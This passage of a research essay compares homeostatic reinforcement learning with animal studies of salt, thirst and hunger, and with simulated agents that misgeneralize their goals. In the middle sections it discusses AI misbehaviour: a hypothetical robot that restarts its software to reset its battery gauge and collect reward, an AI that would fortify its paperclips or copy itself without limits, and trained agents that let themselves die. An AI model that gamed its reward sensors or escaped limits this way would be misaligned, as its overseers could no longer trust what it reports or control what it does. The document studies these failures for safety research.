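| 90% charge, five parcels waiting | +775 | +100 |
| 40% charge, five parcels waiting | +275 | +2,700 |
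| 90% charge, one parcel waiting | −25 | +100 |

The robot works while parcels are piling up, charges when its battery is low, and tops up before delivering the last parcel. When the battery is full and no parcels are waiting, it can get no more reward. The factor of 100 is again the designers' choice.

The AI safety researcher Roland Pihlakas argues that objectives of this kind are safer than ones an agent can pursue without limit. Pihlakas starts from the "paperclip maximiser", an imagined AI that converts everything it can reach into paperclips. If each clip earns one point, the millionth is worth as much as the first. With a target of 100 clips, and drive defined as the square of the shortfall or excess, the first clip earns 199 points, the hundredth earns 1, and the 101st loses 1.

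Pihlakas recommends giving an agent several such objectives at once. Squaring penalizes one large deviation more than several small ones that add up to the same amount. A single deviation of 10 carries a penalty of 100, while ten deviations of 1 carry a total penalty of 10. The agent does better by keeping all its objectives roughly met than by perfecting one and neglecting the rest. Pihlakas expects such an agent to rest once its needs are met and to be easier to interrupt. Even safety checks should have a point at which they are enough, since an AI could otherwise use endless resources confirming that it had done no harm.

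One reader replied that a limited target does not limit the effort an agent puts into securing it. An AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips might build a fortress around them to prevent theft. An AI too lazy to do this could make a copy of itself without the laziness. The arithmetic supports the reader's worry. With 100 clips in the bin and a 1% chance that someone takes them all, the expected drive is 0.01 × 100² = 100, so removing that risk is worth as much to the agent as finding ten missing clips.

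Pihlakas answers that building walls uses resources and disturbs other objectives, that an agent remains responsible for what its copies do, and that satiable needs are only one of several properties a safe agent requires. This is convincing if the designers have included the objectives that the walls would disturb, but nothing in the drive function protects an objective they left out. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect less extreme behaviour from agents of moderate ability, but it doesn't guarantee restraint. Similarly, Redwood Research doesn't expect satisfying those AI preferences that take few resources to satisfy to remain safe once AIs are vastly more powerful than people.

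### When the reading differs from the need

An agent can calculate its drive only from what it senses. Keramati and Gutkin build this into their theory. A meal takes time to digest, so they assume that the animal estimates its effect from taste and smell:

r = D(H) − D(H + K̂)

where K̂ is the estimated effect and K remains the true one. This explains why food delivered into a vein is not rewarding, since the animal tastes nothing and K̂ is zero. It also explains why animals seek saccharin, which tastes sweet but supplies no energy. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the same theory to dopamine recordings.

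Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their central result fails if K̂, the animal's estimate of the amount K that a meal supplies, is systematically wrong. They model very tasty food by adding a bonus T to its reward, regardless of the animal's need. For a squared drive, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K). If a meal supplies 30 units and T is 600, the animal behaves as though its set point were 110 instead of 100. It will then accept a meal whenever its internal level is below 95, rather than only below 85.

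A robot could learn to exploit this gap. Suppose restarting its software resets its battery gauge to 100%, whatever the real charge. When the gauge reads 40%, an ordinary docking raises the reading to 70% and gives a reward of 2,700, while a restart raises it to 100% and gives 3,600. Training would teach the robot to restart. The equivalence proof would still hold for the reading, but not for the real charge, and the robot would keep its gauge near 100% while its battery ran flat.

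Animals are partly protected from such errors because they can learn from later outcomes. If a taste stops predicting nutrition, they can revise their estimate. A robot could similarly compare its gauge with how far it travels on a charge. Yoshida and Man add that homeostatic agents should have vulnerable bodies, in which poor regulation makes further regulation harder. But the robot learns nothing from running flat unless that counts as a loss. If the gauge showed 100% to the end, the drive calculated from it would be zero when the motors stopped.

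A more practical remedy is to measure the battery with separate equipment during training and calculate reward from that measurement. The robot would still use its own gauge to decide when to dock, but resetting the gauge would bring it no reward. A faulty gauge could still mislead the robot after training, but the robot would not have learned to cause the fault. The sensor problem also affects every other kind of reward, since a parcel counter can be wrong as easily as a battery gauge. Need-based reward doesn't remove it, but a bodily level may be easier to check than something like helpfulness.

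### Levels the agent has never experienced

An agent can learn wrong values even if the reward is correct at every level of charge. Suppose an agent eats equally often at levels 40 and 90, where the rewards are 2,700 and −300, but stores only one value for eating. That value will settle at about 1,200, the average of the two, so the agent will keep eating at 90, where food does harm. To avoid this, its value estimates must take the internal state as an input, as they do in Keramati and Gutkin's theory.

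The agent must then extrapolate to levels it has never experienced. Suppose it has eaten only at level 90, where a meal gave a reward of −300, and at level 80, where it gave +300. A straight line through those points correctly predicts +2,700 at level 40, because with a squared drive the reward for a fixed meal rises linearly as the level falls. A learner whose estimates flatten out beyond its experience would predict only about +300. Even when the immediate reward is linear, the long-run value of an action may not be, because it also depends on what the agent does next.

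If the robot's operators had used need-based reward from the start but still kept the battery full, docking would have added no charge and earned no reward. The stored value of docking would then be 0 instead of −1. At 5% charge, the robot would have no aversion to the charger, but no reason to go there either.

With need-based reward, a single visit to the dock would teach the robot that docking is valuable, because charging from 5% to 35% lowers its drive from 9,025 to 4,225, which gives a reward of 4,800. But a revaluation test measures the choice the robot makes before that visit, and a better reward alone does not change that choice.

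The obvious remedy is to vary the battery level in training, but extreme levels can be dangerous to explore. Keramati and Gutkin show that an agent can learn to avoid them without reaching them. Their simulated agent starts with no knowledge and moves its internal level up or down one unit at a time. At first it moves at random, so it has only about a one in a thousand chance of taking ten steps in a row in the same direction. Each time it returns to a level, it has already learned that moving further from the set point is punished. In a million trials, an agent that started 30 units from the set point never went beyond 40.

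This makes learning safer, but the better the agent regulates itself, the less it learns about extreme states. If something outside its control pushes it into one, such as a technician forgetting to plug the robot in over a weekend, it will have no experience to guide it.

Another remedy is to let the agent calculate the reward in advance. In a model-based version of the theory, the agent learns how each action changes its internal state, then applies the drive function to the predicted state. Yoshida and colleagues describe an intermediate case in which the agent knows how its body works and what it needs, but has to learn about the outside world. This would make the robot much like the planner that can apply its true scoring formula to an imagined docking at 5%.

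Such an agent still has to predict correctly how its body will respond. In *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) simulated agents that learn to do this with neural networks. They also dropped the original theory's assumption that the body stays the same unless the agent acts. Under that assumption, an agent could stop acting for good once it reached its set point, but a real body keeps using energy. Their agents receive each variable's distance from its set point as an input and learn how that distance changes over time.

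A learned model of the body has to extrapolate as well. A robot that has docked only with a full battery may predict that docking adds no charge at 5% either. Designers can prevent this mistake more easily than a wrong value, because they know how batteries charge and can build that knowledge into the model. A robot whose model predicted that docking would raise its charge from 5% to 35% could calculate the reward of 4,800 in advance and go to the charger the first time its battery ran low.

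## Whether animals want the right thing in a need they have never felt

A robot with a built-in drive and a correct model of its battery could go to the charger the first time its charge ran low. Animals might do something similar, because evolution has had a long time to build in responses to common needs. Psychologists can check this with a revaluation test in which the animal has never had the outcome in its new bodily state. Rats passed such a test in their first salt shortage, but in many other experiments they did not adjust their behavior to a new need until they had tasted the outcome in the new state.

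### A cue for very salty water

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, fitted each of 12 female rats with a small tube that carried liquid into the mouth. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, followed by a squirt of 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. The salt came whatever the rat did, so the lever was only a signal. A second lever, with a different sound, was followed by a pleasant 17% sugar solution, and a third lever was followed by nothing.

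After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away when the salt lever appeared and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. They approached the sugar lever and nibbled it. Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with two drugs, furosemide and deoxycorticosterone, that together produce the brain signals of a sodium shortage. The next day, the researchers presented the levers again but delivered no liquid, so the rats could not discover that salt now tasted good.

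The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, then sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the salt shortage had no effect.

| Behaviour during the shortage, before tasting salt | Change from earlier days | p |
|---|---|---|
| Overall response to the salt lever, first presentation | From avoidance to eager approach | 0.001 |
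| Approaching the salt lever, first presentation | More | 0.038 |
| Grasping, sniffing and nibbling the salt lever | More | 0.008 |
| Pressing the salt lever | Over 1,000% more than on any earlier day | 0.012 |
| Approaching the sugar lever | No reliable change | 0.487 |
| Approaching the control lever | Stayed near zero | 0.265 |

"Instant" in the paper's title refers to this first re-encounter with the lever. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* describes the rats as changing "almost instantly upon injection", but they had a night to develop the appetite. They had not, however, experienced strong salt in the new state.

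The control lever rules out some simpler explanations. If the drugs had made the rats restless, or if salt-hungry rats liked to lick metal, they should have gone to the control lever too. The sugar lever is less informative, because the rats already approached it so often that there was little room for an increase. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that training with the sugar lever may have helped the rats find any lever attractive. This could explain why they nibbled the salt lever, but not why they started only when they were short of salt.

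Later that day, Robinson and Berridge again delivered the salt each time its lever appeared. The rats stuck out their tongues and licked their paws, which are signs of pleasure, 40 times as often as on any earlier day. They showed disgust less than half as often as before. But their attraction to the lever did not increase further. If the attraction had depended on learning that salt now tasted good, it should have grown during these trials.

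The rats then had free access to salt for five days, which ended the shortage. When they saw the levers again, without any liquid, they partly resumed avoiding the salt lever (p = 0.011). They had not tasted the 9% solution since the day of the shortage, when they had enjoyed it. If that experience had raised a stored value for the lever, the value should have stayed high, so the renewed avoidance suggests that the lever's attraction depended on the rats' current need. The avoidance may have returned only partly because the pleasant experience had left some stored value behind.

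Twelve rats are a small sample, and the weakest of these results (p = 0.038) would not be convincing alone. But Robinson and Berridge compared each rat with itself, and essentially every rat switched from avoidance to approach. *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats* (2005) reports a similar result with places instead of levers. Rats drank salt solution in one compartment and water in another on alternate days. Later, given a choice between the empty compartments, rats short of sodium preferred the one where they had drunk salt solution, and normal rats preferred the one where they had drunk water. When the experimenters reversed the rats' states, their preferences also reversed.

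Robinson and Berridge also measured Fos, a protein that neurons make after strong activity, in the brains of 21 other rats. The salt lever and the shortage together raised Fos by up to 1,700% in one part of the nucleus accumbens, compared with normal rats. The shortage alone produced smaller increases in fewer regions. This suggests that the brain combined the cue with the need, as the κ model assumes. But the groups were small, and the increase in the orbitofrontal cortex, which the paper's summary lists among the affected regions, was not statistically reliable (p = 0.111).

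Robinson and Berridge conclude that the rats remembered the taste itself, and that their brains gave this memory a new value when the lever appeared. Byrnes considers the possibility that the rats had learned earlier in life that salt is good in a shortage, since rat feed is slightly salty and they may occasionally have been a little short of salt. They would have had to apply that lesson to a taste that had disgusted them at least 50 times. Byrnes does not favour this explanation, but it is hard to exclude, because no rat can grow up without sodium.

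### Needs whose effects rats had to learn

Other rats failed to adjust to needs they had felt many times. Anthony Dickinson and Gerard Dawson trained hungry rats to work a lever and a chain, one for sugar water and the other for dry food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and tested them without rewards. Only the sugar water relieves thirst, so a rat that took its thirst into account should have favoured the action that had earned sugar water. The rats did so only if they had previously consumed both rewards while thirsty.

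Psychologists call this kind of experience *incentive learning*, because the animal learns directly how good an outcome is in a given state. *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) tested whether rats also need incentive learning when they become less thirsty. For six days, 32 rats alternated between having free access to water and going without it for 22.5 hours. Half of them tasted the future reward, a flavoured sugar or starch solution, on their thirsty days, and the rest tasted it on the other days. All the rats then learned to press a lever for it while thirsty.

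Before the test, half the rats in each group could drink as much water as they wanted. In the test, pressing the lever produced nothing for 30 minutes. The table shows how many times the rats pressed it, compared with their last training session.

| First tasted the reward when | Tested when | Presses, as a share of the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
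| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |

The important comparison is between the last two rows. Neither group was thirsty, but only the rats that had tasted the reward when not thirsty pressed less. They differed reliably from the other three groups taken together. Those three did not differ reliably from one another, so the 107% figure is not evidence that rats work harder when they stop being thirsty.

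Lopez and colleagues also tested whether the experience had made the rats less eager in general. They gave another 24 rats two rewards, one for pulling a chain and one for pressing a lever. Each rat had tasted one reward while thirsty and the other while not thirsty. When the rats were no longer thirsty, they performed less of the action whose reward they had tasted while not thirsty. A general loss of eagerness would have reduced both actions equally.

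The same thing happens when a need grows. Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, trained rats that had plenty of water and tested them when they were thirsty. While the lever produced no reward, thirst made the rats press it more only if they had already drunk the reward while thirsty. Once the lever produced the reward again, all the thirsty rats pressed much faster than rats that were not thirsty, whatever their earlier experience. Thirst had made the drink more rewarding, but the inexperienced rats did not take this into account until they drank it.

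Bernard Balleine found the same pattern with hunger in 1992. Rats that had learned to press a lever for pellets while hungry kept pressing when full, unless they had previously eaten the pellets while full. Rats that had learned while full did not press more when hungry, unless they had previously eaten the food while hungry. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* replicated the first result and found that the size of the effect depended on how long the rats had trained.

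An experiment on heat is the closest of these to the delivery robot's situation. As Lopez and colleagues describe it, Hendersen and Graham trained rats in a hot room to avoid a heat lamp, then tested them in a cold room, where its warmth should have been welcome. The rats avoided the lamp as much as before unless they had already experienced it in the cold without being able to control it. The robot's aversion to its charger could persist in the same way.

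The newness of a need therefore cannot explain why rats fail to adjust to it. The rats in the salt experiment adjusted at once, though they had probably never been seriously short of salt. The rats in the thirst experiments failed even though they had been thirsty many times, but they had never had a particular drink while thirsty.

Experience with a similar outcome can sometimes be enough. According to Byrnes's essay, Shipley and Colwill repeated the experiment on hunger and thirst with more dilute sugar water, and even without any special experience, their rats favoured the action that produced it. Dickinson and Balleine got the same result and suggested that the dilute solution tasted like plain water, which the rats had drunk when thirsty all their lives. An animal's apparent first choice in a new state can therefore depend on old learning, so experimenters have to consider everything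 it has eaten or drunk, not just what they gave it during training.

### Actions close to the reward

Balleine's rats had to press a lever and then push open a flap to reach their food. Without incentive learning, a change in hunger immediately affected how they opened the flap but not how they pressed the lever. Each rat therefore seemed to open the flap according to its current need while still pressing the lever according to its past experience.

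The flap may have smelled of food, or pushing it may have been a different kind of action from pressing a lever. But in 1995 Balleine and colleagues removed the flap, and lever pressing then adjusted immediately to a change in hunger. They also trained rats to perform two actions in sequence, one on a lever and one on a chain, for food pellets. When the rats were full, they performed the second action less often, but not the first. Eating the pellets while full made them perform the first action less often too.

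Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, found the same difference when illness made a reward unpleasant. They trained 16 thirsty rats on a two-action sequence and rewarded them with sugar water in a single session. Half of the rats received an injection that made them ill right after this session, and the rest received it six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sugar. In a test without sugar the next day, the first group performed the second action less often than the other group, but the first action just as often.

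In a second experiment, all the rats became ill immediately after the session. Half of them then tasted the sugar again, while the others tasted only water. Those that had tasted the sugar again performed the first action less often in the test. Tasting it again made no difference to the second action, which was already infrequent.

This helps explain why two laboratories disagreed. Robert Rescorla had found that rats worked less for a food that had made them ill, even if they had not tasted it again, whereas Balleine and Dickinson had found that the rats had to taste it again first. In Balleine and Dickinson's cages, rats had to press a lever and then open a flap to reach the food. Rescorla's cages had no flap, so pressing the lever was the last action before the rat reached its food.

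When Balleine and colleagues started delivering the sugar again, the rats in the first group soon performed both actions less often. They clearly disliked the sugar, but until they tasted it again, this dislike had affected only the action closest to it.

### Three explanations of the contrast

Dickinson and Balleine propose in *Motivational control of goal directed action* that two processes control behaviour. In the Pavlovian process, a cue influences an animal according to its current need, even if the animal has never had what the cue predicts while in that state. In the instrumental process, the animal knows that an action leads to an outcome but has to learn from experience what the outcome is worth in each state. The salt lever was a Pavlovian cue, which would explain why rats approached it at once. Pressing a lever for sugar water is an instrumental action, so thirsty rats would first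 have to learn that sugar water is worth more when they are thirsty.

Byrnes thinks the key factor is how directly the cue or action leads to the outcome. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds, and the salt arrived the instant it withdrew. A rat that pressed a lever for sugar water still had to walk to the drink and open a flap, so the bodily predictions that drive the innate circuits in Byrnes's account would have been weak when it pressed the lever. Animals learn the connection between a light and the event it predicts much less well if the light turns off even a few seconds before the event. Clicker trainers rely on the same fact when they click at the exact moment a pet does what they want.

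A third possibility is that evolution gave rats a response to salt that they lack for sugar water, because a shortage of salt can kill and wild animals often experience one. Byrnes mentions this as a possible alternative or addition to the explanation based on delay.

The three explanations predict different results in experiments that separate these factors. In the first column of the table, a single handle controls both outcomes, so the sight of the handle can't favour either outcome.

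| Explanation | In a first salt shortage, pushing a handle left puts salt in the mouth and pushing it right puts water there | In a first salt shortage, a light appears that has always gone off ten seconds before salt arrived | In thirst, a light appears that has always stayed on until a distinctive drink arrived, one the rat has never had while thirsty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlovian against instrumental learning | No preference until the rat tastes salt | The light attracts at once, if the rat has learned the connection | The light attracts more at once |
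| Delay | The rat pushes left at once | The light attracts weakly or not at all | The light attracts more at once |
| Innate wiring for salt alone | The rat pushes left at once | The light attracts at once, if the rat has learned the connection | No change until the rat has the drink |

Salt-specific wiring cannot explain the whole contrast, because hunger immediately affected whether rats opened the flap, and no salt was involved. Salt can also produce the opposite result. Robinson and Berridge report that rats newly short of salt have had to taste it again before they would pursue actions that used to earn it. Still, unless the rats learned the rule from their earlier diet, all of these explanations seem to require some innate response to salt, because nothing in their training showed them that salt would become pleasant.

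In a 1983 experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas, rats short of salt pressed a lever more, although they had never tasted salt in that state. This seems at first to show that instrumental actions can adjust immediately. In Byrnes's simplified description, the cage had one door to salt water and another to plain water. For some rats, pressing the lever opened the salt door, and the water door opened by itself. For the others, the doors' roles were swapped. Both doors opened equally often.

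When the rats were short of salt, those whose lever pressing had led to salt and those whose pressing had led to water pressed equally often. Being in a cage where they had tasted salt apparently excited them, and they pressed the lever because it was an obvious thing to do, not because of what pressing had led to. A robot that worked this way might become more active near its charger when its battery was low without being any more likely to dock.

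This result fits both the Pavlovian explanation and the delay explanation. In Byrnes's view, walking from the lever to the salt took too long for the rats to connect pressing with the taste, whereas they were already in the cage when the salt arrived. Dickinson and Balleine could reply that the cage was a Pavlovian cue. The original salt experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations either, because its lever was both a Pavlovian cue and the last thing before the salt.

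The two-action sequences give some support to Byrnes, since both actions were instrumental but only the one closer to the reward adjusted at once. But the delay before the reward cannot be all that matters. Balleine and colleagues found that rats were most likely to perform the second action within two seconds of the first, so the first action was usually only slightly further from the reward. The salt lever attracted rats from the moment it appeared, eight seconds before the salt used to arrive. Byrnes suggests that the rats learned about the lever in the moment just before the salt arrived, and responded in the same way when they first saw it. If so, the explanation depends on whether anything comes between the cue and the outcome, as well as on how long the rat has to wait.

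Balleine and colleagues also considered whether rats might have only a vague idea of the reward during the first action and a more specific one during the second. A change to specific features, such as the taste, would then affect the second action more. It is less clear why tasting the sugar again should affect the first action. They suggest that the rats connect the first action with the sugar's less noticeable features, which become unpleasant only when the rats experience them together with the now disgusting taste.

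They also discuss evidence for two separate processes. Corbit and Balleine found that a Pavlovian cue trained separately made rats perform the second action more, but not the first. In another study, damage to the shell of the nucleus accumbens stopped Pavlovian cues from influencing actions, but the rats could still adjust when they had eaten their fill of a food. Damage to the core, a neighbouring part, had the reverse effect. This is good evidence that rats have more than one system for motivation. It does not settle whether the systems differ in the kind of learning they use or in how far ahead they can predict, and Byrnes's account also assigns different predictions to different parts of the brain.

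At present, closeness to the outcome is a better guide to when rats will adjust than the type of training procedure, but the mechanism is uncertain. The handle experiment in the table would be particularly informative because it removes the delay between an instrumental action and its outcome.

### Dopamine responses to water and salt

If drive reduction determines reward, the same drop of salt water should be rewarding in one state and punishing in another. Ozawa, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible value coding in the mesolimbic dopamine system*, tested this in mice by measuring the activity of dopamine neurons in some and the release of dopamine in the nucleus accumbens in others. The mice licked a spout for single drops of water, 1.8% salt solution or 4.4% salt solution (both strengths are approximate). They were tested first when thirsty, then when short of salt, and then when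 thirsty again.

Thirsty mice kept licking for water, and their dopamine activity increased. When they received strong salt solution, they quickly stopped licking, and their dopamine activity rose briefly and then fell below its starting level. When the mice were short of salt, salt increased dopamine activity and water reduced it. The original responses returned when the mice were thirsty again, and dopamine release changed in the same way throughout.

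Ozawa and colleagues reproduced the pattern with a homeostatic reinforcement learning model whose drive depended on both water and sodium. In the model, water is punishing during a salt shortage because it dilutes the remaining sodium. Strong salt solution is punishing during thirst because the harm from extra sodium outweighs the benefit of the water. A model that tracked only one of the two would not capture these trade-offs.

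The experiment shows that the reward value of a taste depends on current need, but it does not test whether a learned cue changes value in a need the animal has never felt. Ozawa and colleagues measured the response to the liquid itself. Before the test, the mice had also spent at least three days earning salt solution while short of salt, so they had plenty of chances to learn that it was good. The dopamine signal may also have partly reflected licking, since the two rose and fell together.

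*Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) supports the result about taste with other recordings, which showed that a sodium shortage changed how rats' dopamine neurons responded to the taste of salt. Evidence about cues is more mixed, because the dopamine neurons that Cone and colleagues recorded responded to salt but not to a cue learned before the shortage.

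Dopamine can reflect a change in a familiar need while an animal is making a choice. Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, recorded dopamine release while rats chose between food and sugar solution after eating their fill of one. The dopamine response to that reward fell, and in rats that had filled up on food, the response to sugar solution rose. The earlier pattern returned when the rats were hungry again.

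### When the signal differs from the need

Even in the salt experiment, the rats' behaviour followed the brain's signals of a need, which experimenters can produce with drugs. Animals also recognise an outcome by a signal, such as its taste, which can differ from what the body receives. When Ozawa and colleagues added amiloride, a drug that blocks the tongue's sodium channels, mice short of salt no longer licked more for salt solution, because they could not properly taste the sodium it still contained.

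Saccharin is the opposite case, because its sweet taste signals energy that it doesn't provide. In 1950, Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby showed that hungry rats would still learn to choose the side of a maze where they could drink saccharin solution. This fits Keramati and Gutkin's assumption that animals estimate a food's effect from its taste.

Signals from the gut can correct such a mistake because they depend on what reaches the animal's body, but they act more slowly. Ozawa and colleagues describe earlier work in which the feel of water in the mouth quickly activated dopamine neurons, while water absorbed from the gut produced a gradual rise over several minutes.

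In *The gut–brain axis mediates sugar preference*, Tan, Sisto and colleagues (2020) found that gut signals can also change what an animal chooses. They gave mice one bottle of sugar solution and one of artificial sweetener. The mice drank similar amounts from both at first, but within two days they drank almost entirely from the sugar bottle. Sugar in the gut activated brainstem neurons through the vagus nerve, and mice whose brainstem neurons could not pass on this signal did not develop the preference. The mice therefore chose by sweetness at first and came to prefer sugar only after their guts had repeatedly received it.

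## Whether agents in simulated worlds keep the right goal outside training

Psychologists can't be certain what a rat had already learned about salt when an experiment began. The designers of simulated agents choose everything that happens in training, so they know which test situations are new. Researchers have used this control to alter an agent's internal variables, move it to a new environment, or train it further on a different goal. New environments have produced the clearest failures. Altering internal variables has received the least attention, though it most resembles a rat's first salt shortage.

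### Agents with a body to look after

The researchers who proposed interoceptive AI built EVAAA (Lee et al., 2025), a simulated survival world, to test agents with internal needs. Each agent has four internal variables: satiation, hydration, body temperature and tissue damage. An episode ends if any of them leaves its viable range. Reward depends on how close the variables are to their set points, as in homeostatic reinforcement learning, so tasks don't need separate rewards.

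The agents have a small colour camera and can sense smells, heat and collisions, as well as their own four variables. They train in worlds of increasing difficulty. The easiest is an open field with food and water, while the hardest has a predator and a cycle of day and night. Lee and colleagues compared three learning algorithms. DQN is a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, PPO adjusts the policy directly, and DreamerV3 learns a model of the world and uses it to plan. DQN and PPO survived only in the simplest world. DreamerV3 lasted longest in every world, but its survival also fell sharply in the hardest.

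The agents then faced seven tests outside training. In one, they had to choose between two resources based on what they lacked. In another, they had to weigh the benefit of a resource against the risk of injury. In a third, their internal state changed suddenly and they had to switch goals. Eight people who did the same tests succeeded almost every time, far more often than any algorithm. DreamerV3 again did best among the algorithms, but its results were uneven, and training in harder worlds did not reliably improve them.

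These failures are hard to interpret as failures of motivation. An agent that dies of thirst in a maze may have been looking for water. The choice between two resources is more informative. Some agents set off towards the wrong resource and then turned back, which suggests that their need did guide them. When the researchers removed the readings of the internal variables, the agents failed to learn at all, so the successful agents were using their internal state, at least at levels they had encountered in training.

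One group of agents, trained in a world where food appeared in a single region chosen at random, learned to end their own episodes. When they couldn't find food in a later test, they let themselves die. A reward based on the body can favour this if the penalty for dying is smaller than the loss the agent expects from continuing to search. The reward no longer matched the need to stay alive once the episode could end.

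*Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation* (Yoshida, 2025) studied a much simpler body. The agent has one internal variable, energy, with a set point of 0, and it dies if its energy reaches 1 or −1. Each step uses 0.05 units. The agent can rest or try one of three places, only one of which has food. Trying the right place supplies 0.12 units nine times out of ten. Starting from the set point, an agent that finds no food dies after about 20 steps, and one that keeps eating dies from too much energy after about 17. The food has a 1% chance of moving at each step, so it moves about 20 times in a full life of 2,000 steps.

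Yoshida kept the network's weights fixed during each test, so the agent could not learn by changing them. But the network was *recurrent*, so it could carry information from one step to the next. Agents that received their energy level and their own last action learned to search when the food moved. They survived longer than agents that received only their energy level. Those agents could tell that they had eaten but not where, and they lived long only when the food happened to stay in one place. A third group, which also received its last reward, learned most efficiently and soon survived for the full 2,000 steps.

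Freezing a robot's weights does not rule out learning during a revaluation test, because a robot with a recurrent network could still learn from an accidental docking.

Laurencon and colleagues also report that once their simulated agent knew where the supplies were, it returned directly to them when it ran short, but it had run short many times while learning. In Yoshida's experiment, the location of food changed but the energy levels were familiar. EVAAA's sudden changes of internal state most resemble the salt experiment, but the agents had probably passed through similar levels in training, since their satiation and hydration fall continually.

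So these experiments show that agents with need-based rewards can follow familiar needs, but none tests an internal state that training deliberately left out. A researcher could do this in EVAAA by keeping hydration at its set point throughout training, with water still available to drink, and letting hydration fall for the first time in the test. The agent's hydration reading would never have changed during training, so its network would have had no chance to learn what a low reading means. AlphaGalileo reports that the team next plans to study how bodily damage changes an agent's attention and planning.

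### An agent that ran past the coin

The best-known failures come from agents without bodies. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

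Counting coins alone would have hidden this, because an agent on its way to the end often hits the coin by accident. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The standard agent could have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the original experiment and then made the coin invisible. Their agent earned almost the same reward as before, so it had probably not been aiming at the coin.

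It is less clear what the agent was aiming at. It had two parts, an "actor" that chose actions and a "critic" that estimated value. Langosco and colleagues altered the game so that the agent could walk through the wall at the end of the level. The critic gave the highest value to standing at the wall, and its estimate was much the same with or without a coin. But the actor kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it reached it. An agent's stored values and its behaviour can therefore point to two different goals, neither of which is the intended one. This complicates the view that behaviour simply follows stored values.

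Researchers also need to distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from one that is confused. Langosco and colleagues did this in a small grid by testing whether each path was better explained by the agent heading for some square or by it following fixed rules without a goal. For an agent that went to where the goal had been in training, they estimated a 0.9999 probability that it was pursuing a goal. The probability was about 0.07 for an agent that had only memorised a route and got stuck when it started elsewhere.

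Shah and colleagues add that an agent has misgeneralised its goal only if it can achieve the intended one, for example after a little extra training. By this standard, a delivery robot with a jammed wheel might fail to reach its charger without having the wrong goal.

### Keys and shields nobody needed

Two experiments come closer to changing what the agent needs. In *Keys and Chests*, the agent collects keys in a maze and uses up one key to open each chest. It earns reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

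The agent took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys could not open anything. Occasionally it tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it was carrying, and kept trying for the rest of the episode while chests stayed closed. These detours reduced its reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, a chest five steps away is worth about 0.95 of its full reward, but only 0.78 after a 20-step detour.

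The number of keys an agent carries is much like a bodily level, because the agent needs a key when it has none and needs no more once it has enough for every remaining chest. The agent could see how many keys it had, but in training it never had more than it could use, just as the robot never had a low battery in training. The agent kept seeking keys after it had enough, while the robot may make the opposite mistake and not seek power when it needs it.

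Shah and colleagues found the same kind of mistake in a grid with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses a point if it collides with a monster while not carrying a shield. If it is carrying a shield, the monster and the shield both disappear. The agent should therefore collect shields while there are monsters and apples once the monsters are gone.

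Some agents trained in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In tests of 200 steps, they often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields when they could have been collecting apples. They favored shields somewhat less once the monsters were gone, but still more than they should have. Agents trained in episodes of 100 steps behaved almost exactly like agents trained in episodes of 200. After the last monster was gone, they picked up shields about as often as an agent that moved at random.

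The agents trained on short episodes had never earned a point for a shield, so their experience contained evidence of what shields were for, but this evidence had little effect on training. Suppose a shield saves one point when monsters are present and none when they are absent, and monsters are present 98% of the time. A network that values every shield at 0.98, whether or not there are monsters, has an average squared error of about 0.02. If monsters are present only half the time, the best single value is 0.5 and the error is 0.25, nearly 13 times as large. Longer episodes therefore push the network much harder to connect a shield's value with the presence of monsters.

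An agent with a separate stored value for protection, as in the reward bases model of Millidge and colleagues, could stop valuing shields as soon as the last monster disappeared. But its designers would have to list protection as a need and make its weight depend on the number of monsters. The shield experiment shows that an ordinary learner can learn this dependence on its own if it often experiences the world both with and without monsters.

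An agent can also cause the change that makes its goal wrong. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned a point for each tree it cut down, and trees grew back faster when more were left. Under their formula, the chance of a new tree at each step is about 22% with five trees standing, 9% with one, and one in a million with none. While the agent was still unskilled, cutting faster always earned it more points. Once it was skilled enough, it cut down every tree in most copies of its world, then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave trees standing when few remained. When the researchers made it impossible for trees to grow back after all were gone, the agent never recovered.

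This agent was learning throughout, so continual learning does not guarantee that a motivation will adjust in time. An agent can learn from a mistake only if it can still gather new experience afterward. A robot that runs its battery flat may likewise have no chance to learn from the mistake.

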